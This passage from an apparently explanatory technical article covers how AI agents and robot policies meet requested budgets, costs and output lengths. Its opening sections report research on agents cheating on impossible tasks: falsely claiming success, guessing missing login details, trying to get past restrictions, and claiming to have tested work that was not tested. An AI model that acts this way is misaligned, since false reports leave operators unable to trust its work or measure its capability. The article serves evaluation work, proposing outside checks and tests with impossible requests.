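Giving agents a formal way to stop worked better there. In the main test, an agent that failed was told so and had to continue for a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by submitting a set phrase to request a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on the original, solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Agents may therefore report success on impossible tasks partly because the setup gives them no accepted way to stop.

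Tests on newer models show improvement, but the problem remains. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's results from April 2026, gives these cheating rates on impossible tasks:

| Task | Instruction against cheating | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
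| Operating a computer | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row. The instruction seems to have made Claude Opus 4.6 cheat more on computer tasks, so a tester can't assume that a stricter prompt helps.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But in one test it describes, the agent reaches a login screen without login details, and every model tested, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess them in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 went further in trying to get around the restrictions. Anthropic found that some training tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing, and removed them from later training runs. Agents can therefore learn the wrong response to an impossible request from tasks that their developers didn't know were impossible.

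False reports also occur in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) includes an example in which Claude said it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. The model's reasoning may give no warning. According to *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the reasoning before a misleading summary often contains no plan to deceive, and typically reads "Let me summarize what I've done." The post also reports that models which cheat more as agents tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as those about software that doesn't exist. A short test with such questions might therefore give an early warning, though the post calls the evidence weak.

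### A test with known-impossible requests

An operator can add impossible requests to the sweep described earlier:

1. Build requests that certainly can't succeed. Contradictory tests, missing login details and a token budget smaller than the required output all work for agents. For a robot policy, the tester can request a return above the environment's maximum, or a cost below a calculated minimum.
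2. Add requests that are only missing from the data, such as a return and a cost that no recorded episode combines. A model might meet one of these, so the tester should keep the results separate.
3. Give every impossible request a possible twin that looks as similar as the task allows. Without the twins, a model that always answers "impossible" would get a perfect score.
4. Move past the boundary in small steps. A policy may level off just above the best recorded return and collapse further out.
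5. Run agents both with and without a formal way to stop and call for a human.
6. Check the result from outside, with tests the agent can't see or change, and compare it with what the agent reported.
7. Record which response appeared and how much of the budget the agent had used by then.

False successes should be counted separately because they can distort every other number. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the hours a human would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose about tenfold, to more than 270 hours, if METR counted runs with cheating as successes. Leaving those runs out made the estimate too uncertain to use, and METR didn't consider any of the figures reliable.

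Suppose two office agents each receive 20 impossible tasks, with these invented results:

| Response | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses or calls for a human | 13 | 2 |
| Delivers part of the task and says so | 3 | 0 |
| Delivers part of the task without saying so | 0 | 5 |
| Reports a false success within budget | 0 | 9 |
| Overspends | 4 | 4 |

Each agent stayed within budget in 16 of 20 runs, a compliance rate of 80%. Agent B misled the operator in 14 of those runs and agent A in none. But if agent A also refused 6 of the 20 possible twins, the operator would have to decide whether avoiding the false reports is worth losing 30% of the work that could have been done.

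## Correcting the request or enforcing the limit

An operator whose model misses its requested levels can't always retrain it, because the model may belong to another company or training may be too expensive. The operator can still request a different level from the one it wants, look for a better number through cautious trials, or have an outside program stop the model at the limit.

### Entering a different number

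Suppose a sweep of the delivery robot gives mean costs of 14, 18 and 22 for requests of 10, 20 and 30. These invented points lie on a line:

achieved = 10 + 0.4 × requested

An operator who wants a cost of 16 can solve the line's equation for the request, which gives (16 − 10) / 0.4 = 15. For a wanted cost of 10, the line gives a request of 0, but the lowest request in the sweep was 10 and the lowest mean cost was 14. At a request of 0, the robot might reach a cost of 10, level off at 13 or behave erratically. The sweep therefore supports using the line only for wanted costs from 14 to 22.

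A flatter curve narrows this range. With a slope of 0.1, the same three requests would cover only two points of cost.

Correcting the request shifts the mean cost but doesn't reduce the scatter between rounds. Suppose the costs of single rounds have a standard deviation of 4. With a request of 15, about half the rounds cost more than 16. To keep 95% of rounds within 16, the mean would have to drop by about 6.6 points to 9.4, which is below anything in the sweep. With a standard deviation of 1, a mean of 14.4 would be enough, and a request of 11 would produce it.

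The curve may also differ between tasks. If short routes cost 10, 12 and 14 at the three requests and long routes cost 18, 24 and 30, the averages are again 14, 18 and 22. A request of 15 then gives 11 on short routes and 21 on long ones. The average is 16, as wanted, but both kinds of route miss it by 5. The operator would need a separate curve for each kind.

Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, tried this correction on Llama 3 8B, a small language model, using summaries of video transcripts. Requests for 50, 100, 150 and 200 words produced summaries averaging 49.6, 97.9, 136.9 and 169.8 words. They fitted a cubic formula that converts the wanted length into the length to request, and measured how many summaries came within a set tolerance of the wanted length. The second column below is calculated from their published formula.

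| Wanted words | Corrected request | Within tolerance, uncorrected | Within tolerance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| 100 | 113 | 84.0% | 61.7% |
| 150 | 188 | 55.6% | 49.3% |
| 200 | 250 | 26.8% | 49.5% |

The correction improved length accuracy at 200 words but made it worse at 100 and 150. Linear interpolation between the measured averages would give requests of about 103 words for the 100-word target and 170 for the 150-word target, so the cubic formula overcorrected both. Retkowski and Waibel suggest correcting only where the model falls well short.

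Requesting the length in tokens gave a much worse curve. Requests for 50, 100, 150 and 200 tokens gave 136, 162, 202 and 218, so none of them came close to a target of 50. Asking for the equivalent number of words, about 40, raised the share within tolerance from 0.8% to 51.8%.

A program can also measure a draft and ask for a revision before anyone reads it, though a robot can't redo a round this way. At 200 words, one revision raised the share within tolerance from 26.8% to 57.0%, and combining revision with best-of-N selection raised it to 87.8%.

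### Searching for a safe request

For a robot, even the sweep can be dangerous, because some requests may lead to costs above the limit. Wachi and colleagues developed Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS) to find a good request while avoiding such trials. PLS leaves a trained Constrained Decision Transformer unchanged and adjusts only the requested return and cost.

According to their theorem, the gap between achieved and requested levels varies smoothly with the request, so a trial at one request gives information about nearby requests. To use this information, PLS fits one Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown curve, to the achieved cost and another to the achieved reward. For every request, each Gaussian process gives a predicted level and a standard deviation, which is small near past trials and larger further away.

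The program then computes a cautious upper bound on the cost of each request:

upper bound = predicted cost + α × standard deviation

α = √(2 ln(m j² π² / (6Δ)))

Here m is the number of candidate requests, j counts the trials, Δ is the allowed probability of failure, and π is the constant 3.14. With 100 candidates and Δ = 0.05, α is 4.0 at the first trial and 5.0 at the tenth. A predicted cost of 12 with a standard deviation of 1.5 therefore has an upper bound of 18 at the first trial, which is within a limit of 20.

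The search goes as follows:

1. The operator supplies a request that is known to be safe.
2. The robot runs 20 episodes with that request, and the program adds the average cost and reward to the two Gaussian processes.
3. The program accepts a new request if the upper bound at an already accepted one, plus L times the distance between the two, is within the limit. L is the fastest rate at which the cost can change with the request. If the upper bound is 15 and L is 2, every request up to 2.5 units away is acceptable for a limit of 20.
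4. The program first tries the most uncertain of the accepted requests that might enlarge the accepted set. Once little uncertainty remains, it looks for the accepted request with the highest reward.

Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every request the program tries has an expected cost within the limit, though the cost in a single round can still exceed it.

The proof requires a safe request to start from. Wachi and colleagues consider this easy to provide, because the operator can choose low values for both return and cost. But a low requested cost alone doesn't guarantee a low achieved cost, since their Ant-Circle policy incurred a higher cost at a limit of 20 than at 40. In the experiments, they started from requested costs of 0 to 5 combined with moderate returns.

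The experiments also depart from the proof. Wachi and colleagues set L to 0. Step 3 as written would then accept every request once any one request had an upper bound within the limit, so the program presumably checks each request's own upper bound. They also chose by hand how quickly the Gaussian processes let cost and reward vary with the request. If the real cost varies faster than that, the upper bound can be too low.

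PLS belongs to a family of search methods that began with the SafeOpt algorithm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, warn that most implementations of these methods replace the derived value of α with a rule of thumb, such as 2. The derived value usually depends on a measure of the unknown curve's smoothness, for which engineers have no reliable upper bound. In numerical experiments, both problems led to safety violations. PLS doesn't need this measure because it treats the curve as a random draw from the Gaussian process, but the Gaussian process then has to be the right one.

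Fiedler and colleagues propose relying instead on a known value of L and a known limit on the measurement noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L is about as hard to estimate as the smoothness measure, which it estimates from data. An operator who uses any of these methods should therefore ask where the assumed smoothness came from.

### How well the search worked

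PLS kept the average cost within the limit in all nine benchmark tasks, at limits of both 20 and 40. Each of the six methods it was compared with exceeded each limit in at least one task. The unadjusted Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) exceeded the limit in three of the 18 cases:

| Task and limit | CDT cost | PLS cost | CDT reward | PLS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle, 20 | 44.6 | 15.4 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
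| Drone-Circle, 20 | 22.4 | 18.0 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Ant-Run, 40 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The search corrected all three violations with a modest loss of reward. It also improved results that were already within the limit. In Hopper-Velocity with a limit of 40, it raised the reward from 0.67 to 0.84 and lowered the cost from 22.4 to 8.0. Matching the requested cost more closely would not have produced this improvement.

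However, even the best request can't give the policy skills it lacks, and the search doesn't always find the best request. In Ant-Run, the search for a limit of 20 found a request that earned 0.78 at a cost of 15.4. That request also satisfies a limit of 40, but the search at 40 ended with one that earned only 0.70.

These figures describe the policy after the search. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few trials can be unsafe during it, because the guarantee is probabilistic and the Gaussian processes may be inaccurate. Each trial takes 20 episodes, so a search with 30 trials would need 600 delivery rounds. A new limit requires a new search.

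### Ending the reasoning from outside

Tokens are much easier to limit than a safety cost. Anthropic recommends setting max_tokens as a ceiling alongside its advisory task budget.

A cap limits the length of a response but doesn't guarantee an answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* tested seven small open-weight models with a cap of 32,000 tokens. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half the runs reached the cap while the model was still reasoning, so they produced no code. In 94% of the runs that ended this way, the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

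*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, which limits the reasoning but leaves room for an answer. When the reasoning reaches its limit, a program inserts the marker that normally ends it, and the model answers with what it has worked out so far. The program can also enforce a minimum. If the model would stop too early, the program suppresses the marker and adds the word "Wait", which makes the model continue.

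Muennighoff and colleagues tested this on s1, a model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Budget forcing kept the reasoning within the limit in every test. A token limit in the prompt did so in 40% of tests, a step limit in 60%, and a general instruction to think briefly or at length in 50%. These percentages come from at most five tests per method. They also tried generating solutions repeatedly until one was short enough. With a 3,500-token limit, this took an average of 655 attempts per solution.

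Adding "Wait" raised the accuracy of s1 on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. After that, accuracy levelled off and the model began to loop. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that s1 improved at the fourth "Wait" and got worse at the fifth, because it kept switching between answers. Two extra "Waits" left the accuracy of another model, r1-distill-Qwen-32B, at 77.8%. An enforced minimum therefore guarantees that the model uses more tokens, but it may not improve the answer.

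Lowering the token limit made all four models that Wu could test less accurate. Models tolerated larger cuts when more of their reasoning was redundant. The s1 model could still answer correctly with a third of its original output, but models that write short solutions began to lose accuracy when the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed.

Wu told models other than s1 to answer immediately. One of them, r1-distill-Qwen-32B, kept reasoning anyway, so Wu had to leave it out of the test. An instruction to stop is only another request, so to enforce the limit, the operator needs access to the process that generates the tokens. Companies that sell access to a model may not provide this.

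The study of code generation used budget forcing over a much wider range. A program ended the reasoning at limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens, in steps of 4,000, and the model could use the rest of its 32,000-token cap for code. The study averaged accuracy over six benchmark settings and compared it with that of the same model reasoning freely under the same cap.

| Model | Result of forcing an end to the reasoning |
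|---|---|
| CodeReason-7B | Almost 20 percentage points higher at a moderate limit |
| Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B, Llama-R1-8B | Higher at a suitable limit |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B | About the same or slightly higher at a suitable limit |
| OpenReason-7B | Best with no reasoning at all |

These gains are consistent with Wu, where the models rarely reached the highest limits. In the code study, free reasoning often used up the whole token allowance, so stopping it earlier turned many empty outputs into answers. It also saved tokens. Llama-R1-8B used about 300,000 tokens per correct answer when it reasoned freely and 61,000 with its best limit.

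The researchers picked the best limits after seeing the results, so an operator who has to choose a limit in advance should expect smaller gains. The right limit also depends on the task. On short questions about code, the Qwen models gained little after the first few thousand tokens, while on hard programming problems the larger models often kept improving with higher limits. A single limit for mixed work will be too low for some tasks and too high for others.

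For comparison, the researchers prompted the same models to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens. The share of runs that went over this limit fell from 36% to 22% for OLMo3-7B. The effect was much smaller for most of the others, and OpenReason-7B went over more often.

### Letting a program allocate the spending

A cap makes no difference to how an agent uses its budget before the limit. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) hand this decision to an outside program. Their method, the Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), is for agents that answer questions by searching documents. It keeps several lines of research open as branches of a tree:

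1. The program picks a branch, and the language model proposes the next step, such as a search.
2. The same model rates how much that step has added. Li and colleagues ask for a change in score because models tend to overrate their work when asked for an absolute score.
3. The program subtracts the tool calls and tokens used, and picks the next branch.
4. If no branch has produced an answer when the tool calls run out or the tokens run low, the program makes the model answer from the best one.

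The probability of picking a branch with score V is proportional to

V^(1/r)

where r is the remaining share of the tool calls or of the tokens, whichever is smaller. Take two branches with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With a full budget, the program picks the better branch 67% of the time. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4 and the probability is 94%, and with a tenth left it is 99.9%. The program therefore explores widely at first and later concentrates on the most promising branch.

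Li and colleagues compared BAVT with running several independent attempts under the same budget and taking the most common answer. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Model and method | 5 tool calls | 20 tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, independent attempts | 19.4% | 33.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, BAVT | 33.8% | not listed here |
| Qwen3-30B, independent attempts | 28.9% | 29.3% |
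| Qwen3-30B, BAVT | 38.6% | not listed here |

BAVT with five tool calls scored slightly higher than independent attempts with 20 calls on GPT-OSS-20B, and clearly higher on Qwen3-30B. A further test on GPT-OSS-20B with ten calls showed that the tree helps only if something guides how the calls are used. Independent attempts scored 26.8%, and a tree with randomly chosen branches scored 21.5%. Using the model's ratings raised the tree's score to 30.9%, and also accounting for the remaining budget raised it to 38.8%.

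Li and colleagues didn't compare BAVT with a single agent that receives a countdown, which would use less compute. Their budget also counts only output tokens, so it leaves out the input tokens used to reread each branch's history.

They prove that BAVT reaches an answer with any desired probability if the budget is large enough, but that budget can be impractical. For example, if scores range from 0.1 to 1, ten branches are open and the exponent can reach 5, the lowest guaranteed probability of picking the right branch is one in a million. The theorem could then require more than three million steps to complete a three-step line of research. With a budget of five tool calls, an answer is guaranteed only because step 4 forces one, and that answer may be wrong.

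Some tools charge money for each call. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* that agents often overspent even with budget feedback after every call, mainly through repeated retries and unproductive searches. More advanced reasoning models complied better but were too cautious. The paper's planner, INTENT, checks each call before the agent can make it. A separate model simulates the rest of the task as if every call worked, and the planner divides the price of each call by its estimated chance of success to allow for retries.

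Suppose the agent has $5 left and plans a $2 call with a 50% chance of success, followed by a $1 call with an 80% chance. The estimated cost is 2/0.5 + 1/0.8 = $5.25, so at a neutral risk setting the planner blocks the first call and the agent has to find another plan. The planner also blocks any call whose price exceeds the remaining money. Because the price is known before the call, this second check makes the limit strict even if the estimate is wrong.

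### What can be stopped in time

The methods differ in what they guarantee and what they cost:

| Method | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected request | None, though the average should move closer to the wanted level | One sweep, which may include unsafe runs |
| PLS | With a chosen probability, an average cost within the limit at every request tried, if the assumptions hold | Repeated trials, and a new search for each limit |
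| Cap or outside program | A total within the limit in every run, if the program can count or price each step before it happens | Unfinished work or weaker answers, and access to the model's output or tool calls |

Tokens and tool calls meet the condition in the last row. A safety cost usually doesn't, but if an engineer knows the most a stretch can cost, the program can keep that much in reserve. In the round described at the start, the limit was 10 and the first three stretches cost 3, 4 and 5. If no stretch can cost more than 5, the program starts a stretch only when at least 5 points remain. It allows the first two stretches, then stops the robot at a total of 7, with the later parcels undelivered.

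The reserve works only if stopping is safe, and a robot that stops in the middle of a crossing may create a new danger. It also requires a reliable maximum cost for each stretch. If a stretch could include a serious collision, its highest possible cost may exceed the whole limit, and the program would never let the robot leave the depot. The alternative is to predict which actions could cause a collision and block them, but a prediction can be wrong. That error is more serious than cutting off a model one token late, because stopping the robot after a collision doesn't undo the injury.
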